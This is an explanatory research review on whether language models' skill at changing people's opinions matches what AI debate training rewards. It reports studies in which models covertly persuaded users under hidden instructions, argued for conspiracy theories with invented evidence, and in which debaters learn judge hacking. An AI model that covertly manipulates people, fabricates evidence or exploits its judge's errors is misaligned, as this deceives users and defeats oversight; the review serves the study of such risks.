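# Is the skill language models show in changing people's opinions the skill that debate training selects for?

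## What are the two kinds of persuasion, and when would they count as one skill?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change what people believe. Two groups of researchers study this, mostly apart from each other. Social scientists measure whether a conversation with a model shifts a person's opinion on politics or another contested matter. AI safety researchers, who try to keep advanced AI systems reliable and under human control, have models debate each other and train them to win over a judge, which is usually another model. Both groups call the model that does better "more persuasive", but they measure different things, and a model could in principle be good at changing people's opinions but poor at winning debates, or the reverse.

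### An opinion experiment

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants first read a policy statement, for example that the country should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if this makes food, fuel and housing cost more. They then answered three questions on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (the researchers reversed this score), and whether it would have good consequences. They wrote a few lines about their reasons, then began a text chat with a model.

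The model had instructions to win the participant's support for the statement, to seek stronger agreement if the participant already agreed, and not to reveal that persuasion was the goal. Chats ran for two to ten turns and took nine minutes on average. The participant then answered the three questions again.

A change in one person's rating is weak evidence of persuasion, because people give slightly different answers each time and may talk themselves into a new view while explaining the old one. So a control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as dogs, cats or office work. The *persuasive effect* is the average final rating of the people who met a persuader minus that of the control group. If those averages are 62 and 54, the effect is 8 points, which could mean that everybody moved a little or a few people moved a lot. Hackenburg and colleagues also describe adjusting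 for people's first ratings, which makes the estimate more precise.

This number does not depend on whether the policy is wise. The *persuadee*, the person whose opinion the model tries to change, only reports what they think and does not have to be right. No one argues the other side unless the persuadee does. One of the eight persuasion styles in the experiments is called "debate", but the model that uses it advocates a position without facing an opponent.

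### A debate before a judge

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) includes a typical debate, about why the family in a short story is travelling together. One copy of a model argues that they are missionaries who want to colonize new planets, and a second copy argues that they hope to make money. Both copies have the full story. The judge has only the question, the two answers and the debaters' speeches, which may include quotations from the story.

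The debaters write their opening speeches without seeing each other's. The first quotes a character's plan to build up a community and have many children. The second quotes the grandfather on the hundred million dollars he once made. In the second round, each attacks the other's evidence. The first says the remark about money was a personal grievance, and the second says wanting babies is not the same as colonizing planets. The judge then picks a winner and states a confidence between 50 and 100 percent.

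*Debate training* uses this game as a source of reward. Arnesen and colleagues rewarded each speech according to how confident the judge would be in the speaker's side at the end. They did not use the correct answer to calculate the reward.

Two measures matter here, and it is easy to confuse them. A debater's *win rate* is how often the judge picks the side it defends. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the formula for debater D₁ against D₂ before judge J, over N questions, is

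ω₁ = (1/N) Σᵢ 1{J(qᵢ, aᵢ₁, aᵢ₂) = aᵢ₁}

where each term counts 1 if the judge chooses the answer aᵢ₁ that D₁ defends and 0 if not. Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the debaters swap sides and the researchers average the two results. If the average is above one half, Khan and colleagues call D₁ the more persuasive debater. They also convert win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses, in which a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the time.

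*Judge accuracy* is how often the judge picks the correct answer. Researchers usually measure it with two copies of the same model on opposite sides, so that neither side has the better debater. Unlike win rate, judge accuracy requires an answer key.

Debate is usually compared with *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an assigned answer and no opponent replies. In some versions the judge can ask questions. The consultant argues for the correct answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half, so a consultant that always convinces the judge has a win rate of 100 percent but leaves the judge with an accuracy of 50 percent, the same as chance.

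### Why debate, and why model judges

Debate was proposed to address a problem with human feedback. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of their answers, which works only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) considers future systems whose work is too hard for any person to check. It proposes that a second, equally capable system look for faults in that work, and that a person judge the argument between the two. The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

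In one example, a weak judge could settle a question it has no hope of answering alone. Alice, one of two debaters, states how many prime numbers there are in an enormous range and how many of them are in the lower half. If her total is false, her count for at least one of the halves must be false too, and Bob, the other debater, says which. Alice then has to split that half in the same way. Thirty steps reduce a range of about a billion numbers to a single number, and the judge only has to do some addition and check whether that number is prime.

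In complexity theory, a judge limited to quick (polynomial-time) checks can verify answers to problems in the class NP when one party submits a solution. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, which is at least as large as NP and, most theorists believe, much larger. Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, since real debaters do not play perfectly and few arguments about the world split as neatly as a range of numbers.

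The aim has changed little since then. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) examines whether debate gives a weaker judge a better basis for rewarding a stronger model than consultancy or the answer alone does. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) set out what a developer would have to show before relying on a debate-trained system. They assume, among other things, that the human verdicts, or a simulation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough.

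People rarely judge the debates used in training, mostly because of cost. Training needs far more verdicts than a developer could buy from human judges, and Irving and colleagues already expected a model trained to stand in for human judges to decide most debates. They thought this model could be weaker than the debaters if judging is easier than debating, and they suggested checking it by showing the same debates to people.

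Later studies have used different kinds of judges. Arnesen and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo, which they trained further on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used an ordinary small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, to judge debates about mathematics by a model with more potential. They argue that developers could naturally use the previous generation of a model to supervise the training of the next.

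A stand-in judge has its own weaknesses, though, and training can teach a debater to exploit them. *Judge hacking* means getting a higher score by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by giving a better answer or argument. For example, a debater might write more if the judge mistakes length for quality. People have exploitable biases too, but not necessarily the same ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had both people and models judge debates. The people became more accurate, and the models mostly did not.

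### What depends on the answer

If changing people's opinions and winning debates draw on the same skill, a developer who uses debate training to make a model more honest would also make it better at swaying the public for whoever uses it next. Opinion experiments would then be an obvious test of such a model before release, and existing experiments would already give some warning of what to expect.

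Irving and colleagues recognized this difficulty in 2018, under the heading "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" They replied that debate needs an adversary who gains by exposing false statements, and that other kinds of training can also teach deception. The first point holds only while the adversary is present, and a debate-trained model chatting with a voter has no opponent.

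If the skills are separate, a model's success at persuading the public would be no evidence of how well it debates before a model judge, and vice versa. Separate skills would also remove an apparent conflict. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Both findings can be true, because the first is about the accuracy of verdicts and the second is about the accuracy of claims. But anyone who believes in a single skill still has to explain why improving it increased accuracy in one setting and reduced it in the other.

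### Three signs of a single skill

If the two kinds of persuasion are one skill, models should rank in a similar order on both tasks. Training on one task should improve performance on the other, an effect researchers call *transfer*. The same features of the text should also contribute to success on both tasks.

The easiest check is whether models rank in the same order on both skills. A researcher could measure a dozen models' persuasive effect on people and their ratings in debates, then compare the two rankings. But matching rankings would be weak evidence of a single skill, because models that are good at one thing tend to be good at most things. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis, a statistical search for a few hidden traits behind many scores, to the results of 156 models on ten standard tests. A single general factor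 accounted for 75 percent of the variation. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which used 19 models and five tests, the figure was 90 percent.

We should expect a correlation between persuading people and winning debates even if the two tasks share only a need for knowledge and clear writing. Scores in school mathematics and in programming also rise together across models, and nobody concludes that they are the same skill. The correlation is informative only if it holds among models of similar general ability, or remains after a researcher subtracts what the models' other scores would predict. Finding no correlation would be more surprising, and would count against a single skill. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* shows that this can happen, with a correlation of just 0.04 between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge, but its analysis included pairs of tests with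 as few as five models in common, so a single low figure is weak evidence.

Transfer, where training in one skill improves the other, is better evidence because it compares the same model before and after training. An existing debate-trained model could try to persuade members of the public and be compared with the same model before training. To test the reverse, a model built for persuasion could enter a debate tournament. Hackenburg and colleagues have built one that drafts at least twelve replies at each turn and sends the one that a second model predicts will change the person's opinion most. General ability could still explain any improvement, since months of arguing about mathematics may make a model better at mathematics and at much else. A careful experiment would therefore include a third copy of the model, given the same amount of training on some other task. It would also test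 both directions, because debate training might improve persuasion even if practice at persuading people doesn't improve debate.

Even if debate training made a model better at persuading people, that alone would not show which skill had carried over, so the features of the text matter. If training taught the model to find the most relevant evidence, and people responded to that same evidence, the two kinds of persuasion would count as one skill. If it taught the model to format its speeches in a way that a model judge happens to like, its win rate would rise, but people might not find it more persuasive. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) gives some reason to take this second possibility seriously. It compared which single messages change the minds of models and of people, and found agreement only slightly better than chance. Both responded to the same strongest cues, but the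 finer cues differed, with models giving more weight to surface formatting and people to new content. The study used one-off messages rather than debates, so it shows that the two audiences can differ, but not how much they differ as judges of a debate.

Persuading people and winning debates could be partly the same skill. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reviews several attempts to find the abilities behind test scores, which differ on how many there are. Some find one general ability. Another finds separate abilities for comprehension, reasoning and language modelling, with a correlation of 0.51 between comprehension and reasoning, so each accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other. Persuasion and debate could be related in much the same way. Both may depend on finding good evidence quickly, but only a debater needs to take apart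 a prepared opponent's case, and only a persuader needs to work out why a particular person disagrees. In that case, we would expect similar rankings, some transfer, and partial overlap in the features that work.

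## How much do language models change people's opinions?

In experiments so far, reading one text by a language model has typically moved people's opinions by an average of 2 to 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. One conversation has moved them by an average of between about 2 points and more than 10, depending heavily on the topic.

### Estimating the effect

Suppose a computer picks half of 1,000 people at random to chat with a persuader about a policy, while the control group chats about gardening. These are their average ratings of the policy, with invented numbers:

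| | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuader | 48 | 55 | +7 |
| Control group | 50 | 51 | +1 |

Random assignment means the two groups differ only by chance before the chat. If people could pick their own chat, those who chose to discuss politics might already be wavering.

The final averages differ by 4 points, but this is unfair to the persuader, whose group happened to start 2 points lower. Comparing the changes gives 6 points. Researchers often use a regression, which corrects for the first ratings only as far as they predict the final ones:

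effect = (55 − 51) − b × (48 − 50)

Here b is how much higher the final rating tends to be for each extra point on the first rating. If b is 0.9, the effect is 5.8 points.

How much precision this adds depends on how steady opinions are. If the ratings have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people differ) of 30 points, the final ratings alone would give a margin of error of about 3.7 points either way. If first and final ratings correlate at 0.9, the regression cuts that margin to about 1.6 points. Real opinions can be even steadier. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, found a correlation of 0.94 among people who gave their views on feminism twice without talking to a model in between.

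Some papers report the effect in points on a 0 to 100 scale. Others divide it by the standard deviation, which would turn 5.8 points into 0.19 standard deviations. A third group counts how many more people end up supporting the policy, which can give a much larger number, because a small change in opinion is enough to turn someone who was close to supporting it into a supporter.

### Static messages

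The early experiments mostly used *static messages*, texts that people read once without being able to reply. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three such experiments, run in late 2022 with 4,829 Americans and the models GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Participants rated a policy, read a text and rated the policy again. The control group read something irrelevant, such as a history of skiing.

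The model's texts raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points and for an assault weapons ban by 1.8. Across four other policies, including a carbon tax and paid parental leave, the effect was 3.2 points. Texts by ordinary people did about as well, raising support for the smoking ban by 3.4 points and for the weapons ban by 2.4. Bai and colleagues also had earlier participants choose the best of five model texts. This added about 0.9 points to the effect, which could be due to chance.

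In April 2024 Anthropic compared arguments by three generations of its Claude models with arguments by people. Each generation was more persuasive than the one before, and the arguments of the best model, Claude 3 Opus, did not differ significantly from the human ones in persuasiveness. Newer models have since replaced those tested, but the trend suggested that persuasiveness might keep growing as models improved.

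Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, tested whether larger models are more persuasive. They had 24 models ranging widely in size write 720 messages on ten US political issues, and showed the messages to 25,982 people. Persuasiveness grew roughly with the logarithm of model size, so going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) adds about as much persuasiveness as going from 10 billion to 100 billion. The largest models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size.

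Even that small advantage seemed to come from larger models being more coherent and better at staying on topic. Once a model can reliably write a relevant text, extra size apparently adds little. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, since successive generations differ in their training as well as in size. But we would expect skill in argument to keep improving as models get better at reasoning, so static messages are probably not a sensitive test of it. A short text that nobody can question may leave little room for that skill to show.

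### Conversations with voters

In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin, David Rand and colleagues had chatbots argue for one of the two main candidates in each of three national elections. In the United States, they recruited 2,306 citizens, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot randomly assigned to argue for one of them, and then rated their preference again.

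| Experiment | Participants | Shift among people who opposed the chatbot's side |
|---|---|---|
| US presidential election, 2024 | 2,306 | 3.9 points towards Harris, about 2 towards Trump |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 1,530 | about 10 points |
| Polish presidential election, 2025 | 2,118 | about 10 points |

Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, reports a shift of 1.5 points towards Trump. Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, reports a shift of 2.3 points in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. By either figure, the pro-Trump chatbot was less effective than the pro-Harris one.

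The pro-Harris chatbot had about four times the effect of traditional political advertisements in earlier US elections. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that about a third of the US effect remained a month later. About one in 25 Americans, and one in ten Canadians and Poles, also changed which candidate they planned to vote for, according to The Star's *Studies* (2025). Rand added that a stated intention is not the same as a vote.

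One likely reason the effect was so much smaller in the United States is that most Americans had long since made up their minds about Trump. A similar experiment with 500 people in Massachusetts, on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, produced the largest shift of all, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade. A difference between 4 points and 10 may therefore depend more on the topic and the audience than on the chatbot.

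The back-and-forth may not explain why these effects are larger than those of static messages. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared the two formats directly on controversial US issues and found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

### Models compared with human persuaders

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 estimates. Each estimate is the difference between the average results for models and humans, divided by the standard deviation and slightly corrected for small samples (Hedges' g). A value of zero means that models and people did equally well, even if both changed many minds.

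The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If the standard deviation is 30 points, that is an advantage of 0.6 points for the models, which could easily be chance. An earlier and larger meta-analysis covered AI communicators of all kinds, not just language models. It too found them mostly level with people, according to *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?*

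The 12 estimates varied widely, however. Hölbling and colleagues attributed about 76 percent of the variation (the I² statistic) to real differences between the studies and the rest to chance. Models did better than people in some settings and worse in others.

The meta-analysis did not establish which settings favour models. The type of model, the topic and the format each made no significant difference when considered alone. An analysis of all three together suggested that models, compared with human persuaders, do about half a standard deviation better in conversations than in static messages. But that analysis fitted six parameters to only 12 estimates, and its implication that GPT-3 is more persuasive than GPT-4 is a good reason not to trust it. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so it missed both the voter experiments and the later contests between models and expert debaters.

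### Persuasion without instructions

Unlike the researchers in the experiments so far, Frantzi and colleagues didn't ask the model to persuade. They had 616 people in Britain rate whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. Most of them then talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. Some versions of the model had instructions to maintain one of the two positions, if tenable, and one version had no assigned position. A control group recorded their own views without talking to a model, which shows how much people's opinions change just from putting their thoughts into words.

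When the results are converted to a 0 to 100 scale, the model assigned the view that feminism had not gone far enough moved people about 10 points towards that view. The model assigned the view that feminism had gone too far moved people 4 points towards "too far". The model with no assigned position moved people about 4 points towards "not far enough", presumably because it leaned that way. With one model and one topic, we can't tell how common such leanings are, or whether there are fewer good arguments for the "too far" side.

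Counting persuasive techniques is a poor way to measure this kind of influence. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated everyday conversations with five models and found at least one technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies. They counted encouragement and any appeal to logic as techniques, so almost any helpful answer would qualify. Because the users were simulated, the study could not measure whether anyone changed their mind.

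### Do people just say what researchers want to hear?

Most people can guess the point of the experiment after ten minutes with a chatbot that plainly favours a policy, and some may report a change of mind to be helpful. Psychologists call this a demand effect. A control group doesn't remove it, because its members chat about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, and get no hint of which answer the researchers want. In the voter experiments, participants knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. Frantzi and colleagues list demand effects among the limitations of their study.

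One way to reduce the problem is to hide the persuasion and observe a real choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 frequent readers of e-books to choose one to receive after the study. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so the sponsored books were no better on average than the others.

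When an ordinary search page ranked sponsored books higher, 22 percent of people chose a sponsored book. The figure was 27 percent with a chatbot that listed those books first but described them neutrally, and 61 percent with a chatbot instructed to persuade. Only 22 percent of the people who used the persuasive chatbot noticed any steering, so few can have been trying to please the researchers. In another version, the researchers warned people that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books as sponsored. If people were trying to please the researchers, the warning and labels should have raised the figure, but it was 56 percent, which is not significantly different from 61.

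People had little at stake in these choices, though. When Salvi and colleagues offered a dollar instead of the book, most people took the dollar, whichever version they had used. Picking one unfamiliar novel over another is also much easier than giving up a political opinion.

The voter experiments themselves provide some evidence that demand effects don't fully explain the results. Barring the Polish chatbot from citing facts cut its effect by 78 percent, and the same restriction in Canada cut the effect by more than half. It is just as obvious which candidate a chatbot is promoting when it cites no facts, so participants who only wanted to be helpful should have moved about as far. Demand effects may well inflate the averages, but they explain these differences poorly. Some of the US effect lasted a month, but this is weaker evidence because people may remember their earlier answers and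 want to be consistent.

### Do paid participants pay more attention?

Researchers pay people to hold political conversations that few would start on their own. Vargiu and Nai point out that outside an experiment, people can ignore a chatbot, and they also encounter competing messages from many sources. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how much these differences matter.

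Researchers built their own chatbot service, recruited registered voters in three US states and gave them four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly divided 3,160 users into three groups for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's earlier view on universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Universal basic income is a regular payment from the government to everyone. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

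The eight weeks of covert chatbot use moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. Velez and colleagues also estimated the effect on a hypothetical referendum on a basic income of $1,500 a month. The covert chatbot would have shifted the result by 1 percentage point, which is not distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation by 21. These figures count people who switch between supporting the proposal and not supporting it. Average opinion moved by about 12 points in the open conversation, after converting the study's five-point scale to 0 to 100, which is similar to the effects in Canada and Poland.

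Part of the explanation is that the covert chatbot raised basic income in only 3.4 percent of conversations. Forty percent of its users never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to encourage discussion of it. Most political subjects would have come up less often. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform, and abortion in 0.04 percent.

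But the rarity of the arguments can't explain the whole gap. Being in the covert group raised a person's chance of encountering at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If these additional people had shifted as much as people did in the open conversation, the group's effect would have been about half of 0.36, or 0.18. The actual effect was 0.034, which implies that they shifted by only about 0.07. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to argue encountered more than twice as many arguments as users who gave it few, but their opinions shifted no more.

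The covert arguments were also weaker. A typical covert conversation contained 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. The covert conversations could also have taken place weeks before the final survey, whereas the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately. Demand effects, where participants give the answers they think researchers want, may have widened the gap further, since participants found the attempt to persuade them far more obvious in the open conversation.

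Velez and colleagues paid all their participants, so the study doesn't compare paid with unpaid attention. The difference was whether people had to discuss the subject. A side test during the first four weeks gives some idea of how much that requirement matters. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a similar hidden instruction to present social media favourably or, for the comparison group, to give a balanced view. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later.

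The objection about attention is serious for anyone predicting how chatbots will affect an election, because an estimate taken straight from a survey experiment would be far too high. It matters less for judging what models can do. A model can only show skill at persuading people who discuss the subject with it, so the open conversation is the better test, as long as we remember that the setting caused part of the effect.

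### Which ability produced the effect?

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) lists many reasons why a language model might be persuasive. It may draw on obscure facts and the usual counterarguments, infer what the other person is thinking, tailor its case to them, or imitate the persuasive writing in its training data. Any of these could produce an effect of 4 points, as could a topic on which people have weak opinions.

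Two persuaders can change opinions by the same average amount in different ways. In Bai and colleagues' experiments, texts by models and by ordinary people had similar effects, but readers thought that the writers of the models' texts were better informed and more logical, and that the human writers were more original and told more stories. Nearly all the readers assumed that people had written both.

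To find out what makes language models persuasive, researchers have to add or remove one feature at a time. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 information about each reader so it could tailor its message, and found no detectable gain in persuasion. Flattery doesn't seem to explain models' persuasiveness either. In Frantzi and colleagues' voice conversations, people felt more persuaded when the model was agreeable and avoided challenging them, but their opinions moved no further.

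The ban on facts in Canada and Poland is the strongest evidence of what skill the chatbots used, because it shows that much of the effect depended on information. It doesn't show whether they were good at recalling facts, choosing the ones that answered a particular person's doubts, or stating doubtful claims with confidence. An opponent in a debate could challenge a false figure, but in these experiments a false figure increases the average change in opinion whenever the person talking to the chatbot believes it.

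## Why do conversations with AI weaken belief in conspiracy theories?

Conspiracy theories, such as the claim that the US government staged the attacks of 11 September 2001, explain events as the secret work of powerful people. Many psychologists thought that people hold these beliefs to meet emotional needs, like feeling in control or special, and that evidence would therefore do little to change their minds. If they were right, a chatbot that is good at finding facts should rarely persuade a believer.

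### An experiment with believers

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's most advanced model, weaken belief in conspiracy theories. To illustrate the procedure, we can imagine a participant who believes that explosives brought down the Twin Towers.

The survey asks participants to describe a conspiracy theory they find credible and the evidence that led them to believe it, for example that burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. GPT-4 Turbo condenses the theory into one sentence, which the participant rates from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers left out anyone whose rating was below 50.

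The model then receives the participant's own words, the rating and an instruction to persuade them that the theory is wrong. It could respond to this participant's claim by explaining that steel doesn't have to melt for a building to fall. Steel loses about half its strength at around 600°C, far below its melting point, and large fires get hotter than that. The model could instead argue that thousands of people would never keep such a secret, but that argument applies to almost any conspiracy theory. The participant might accept the point about steel and ask why a third tower, which no plane hit, fell on the same day, and the model would then need to answer that too. After three exchanges, which took 8.4 minutes on average in the experiment, the participant rates the same sentence again.

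The control group talked with the same model about the American medical system, firefighters, or whether dogs are better than cats.

Costello and colleagues ran the experiment twice. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group the first time and 12.3 points more the second, a drop of about a fifth from its starting level. In the first experiment, 27 percent of the people who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2 percent of the control group. Even among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by about 6 points.

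The drop also lasted. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after 10 days and after two months, and average belief had barely changed since the end of the conversation. About 14 percent of people didn't respond, but the effect would still be 12.7 points if all of them had returned to their original beliefs.

Belief in other theories fell too, although the conversation hadn't covered them. Participants in the first experiment had rated 15 popular theories beforehand. Their belief in the ones they already accepted fell by 9.4 points, compared with 3.3 in the control group. (Some drop in the control group is normal when researchers pick out people's high ratings and measure them again.)

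As far as the researchers could tell, the model weakened belief in conspiracy theories almost entirely with true statements. A professional fact-checker examined 128 claims from sample conversations on the 11 main topics and rated 127 of them true, one misleading and none false.

The article contained errors. In June 2026 *Science*, the journal that published it, issued a warning to readers, which Phelan summarizes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. The analysis had not applied the screening rules as the article described, and a coding error had added spurious rows to the public dataset. In September 2026 the researchers added corrected files to their data archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. The main analyses now include 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, but belief still falls by about 20 percent and the reduction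 still lasts two months. The researchers also released corrected figures and new supplementary materials, so a formal correction was at least ready by then. The effects in points given above come from the original analysis and may change slightly.

The main finding probably doesn't depend on these errors. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist who was not involved in the work, says in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students reproduced the finding in two independent experiments.

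### Which part of the conversation did the work?

GPT-4 Turbo was polite, wrote at length and presented evidence, and participants knew that they were talking to a machine. Any of these might have helped. In *Just the facts*, a follow-up with 1,297 participants, the same three researchers compared eight versions of the conversation. These are five of the changes they tried:

| Change to the conversation | Did belief still fall? |
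|---|---|
| People knew that the AI aimed to change their minds | Yes |
| People had instructions to debate the AI | Yes |
| The AI offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade | Yes |
| The AI kept its replies short | Yes |
| The AI tried to persuade without any counterevidence | No |

Only the ban on counterevidence undermined the effect. With roughly 160 people per version, the experiment could have missed a drop in belief of a few points, but probably not one as large as the drop in the original study. Of the model's tactics, only those based on reasoning were associated with larger changes in belief. Most participants who felt persuaded said the evidence had persuaded them.

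Politeness doesn't seem to be essential. Rand told Nieman Lab that a model told to skip rapport-building and just present the facts worked equally well. People don't need to believe they are talking to a neutral machine either. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations still worked when participants thought the AI was a human.

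Telling people they are wrong without explaining why does much less. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, in *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, studied 1,224 Americans who believed at least one such theory, for example that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. These theories are centuries old and closely tied to prejudice, so we might expect them to be especially resistant to facts. Some participants discussed their theory with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, some chatted about working from home, and some only read a notice that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

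The debunking conversation reduced belief by 13.1 points compared with the chat about working from home, and by 9.3 points compared with the notice. The 9.3-point difference is good evidence that demand effects don't explain the result, because the notice made the desired answer just as obvious as the conversation did.

About half of the effect remained a month later, a smaller share than in the original study. The effect shrank mostly because belief in the control group also fell over the month. Among the 266 participants who started with an unfavourable view of Jews, the conversation also made that view more favourable, by about 7 points compared with the control group.

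### Does the evidence have to fit the person?

A model that can't use counterevidence also can't answer the believer's own arguments. So we can't tell from that model's failure to persuade whether the evidence must be tailored to the believer or whether any good evidence would work.

Believers in the same theory have very different reasons for believing it, which is one reason to think that fitting the rebuttal to the person matters. In the study by Rabb and colleagues, 112 people discussed the Great Replacement, the theory that Jews are plotting to replace white Christians with other groups. Sixty percent of the claims made in support of it were each made by only one person. For the other five theories, the figure was between 31 and 53 percent. A leaflet that answered the most common claims would miss much of what any particular reader found convincing. Rand points out in MIT Sloan's *Can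 AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024) that human debunkers have the same problem, because they won't be prepared to rebut arguments they have never heard.

A more direct test is to compare a conversation with a list of facts. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, did this in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Participants who believed a conspiracy theory about one of these attacks either discussed it with a model, read a list of the facts known at the time, or chatted about an unrelated topic.

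| | Effect of the conversation, compared with unrelated chat | Effect of the conversation, compared with the list of facts |
|---|---|---|
| Trump (472 participants) | 7.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Kirk (1,042 participants) | 7.5 points | 6.5 points |

Reading the list therefore reduced belief by only about 1 point. A conversation also takes more time and attention than a list, so better-fitting answers may not explain the whole difference.

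These results are compatible with Hackenburg and Margetts's finding that tailoring GPT-4's political messages to information about the reader did not make them more persuasive, because knowing facts about a person is different from knowing their reasons for a belief. A model can only roughly guess from a reader's age or party what would change their mind, whereas a believer who mentions jet fuel has told the model exactly what to address.

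When a model already answers people's specific claims, appealing to their values seems to add little. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) had a model fact-check the claims of 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election. One version tailored its information to the participant, and another tailored its arguments to the participant's values. Both reduced belief in the fraud, with no significant difference between them.

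Specific evidence also seems to help when people do the debunking. PsyPost reports that Stasielowicz analysed data from 28,000 people on many ways of countering conspiracy theories. Examining a theory's dates, timelines and numbers worked better than encouraging general scepticism. Offering another explanation of the event also helped.

Facts explain only part of the effect, though. When the experiment took place, almost nothing was known about the man who shot at Trump, yet the conversations still weakened belief, about half as much as those about older theories did. With few facts available, the model spent less time on evidence and logic than it did with older theories, and more time urging patience while facts were missing, asking questions and recommending reliable sources.

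More was known about Kirk's killer, and in that case the model argued much as it does about older theories, yet the effect was hardly larger. If the supply of facts determined how much people changed their minds, the Kirk conversations should have had a clearly larger effect, although two events are too few to be sure. Showing someone that their own evidence doesn't support their conclusion may be enough, and a model can do that even when it has no better explanation.

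### When the model argues for the conspiracy

A model that argues against a false conspiracy theory can draw on official investigations and decades of work by human debunkers, so it might succeed with little persuasive skill of its own. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of better material from that of persuasive skill by having models argue both for and against conspiracy theories.

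Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75. An automated fact-check later classified 91 percent of the theories as false. Each participant talked with a model randomly assigned to argue for or against the theory. In three of the four experiments, the model was allowed to invent evidence.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
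|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to make only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
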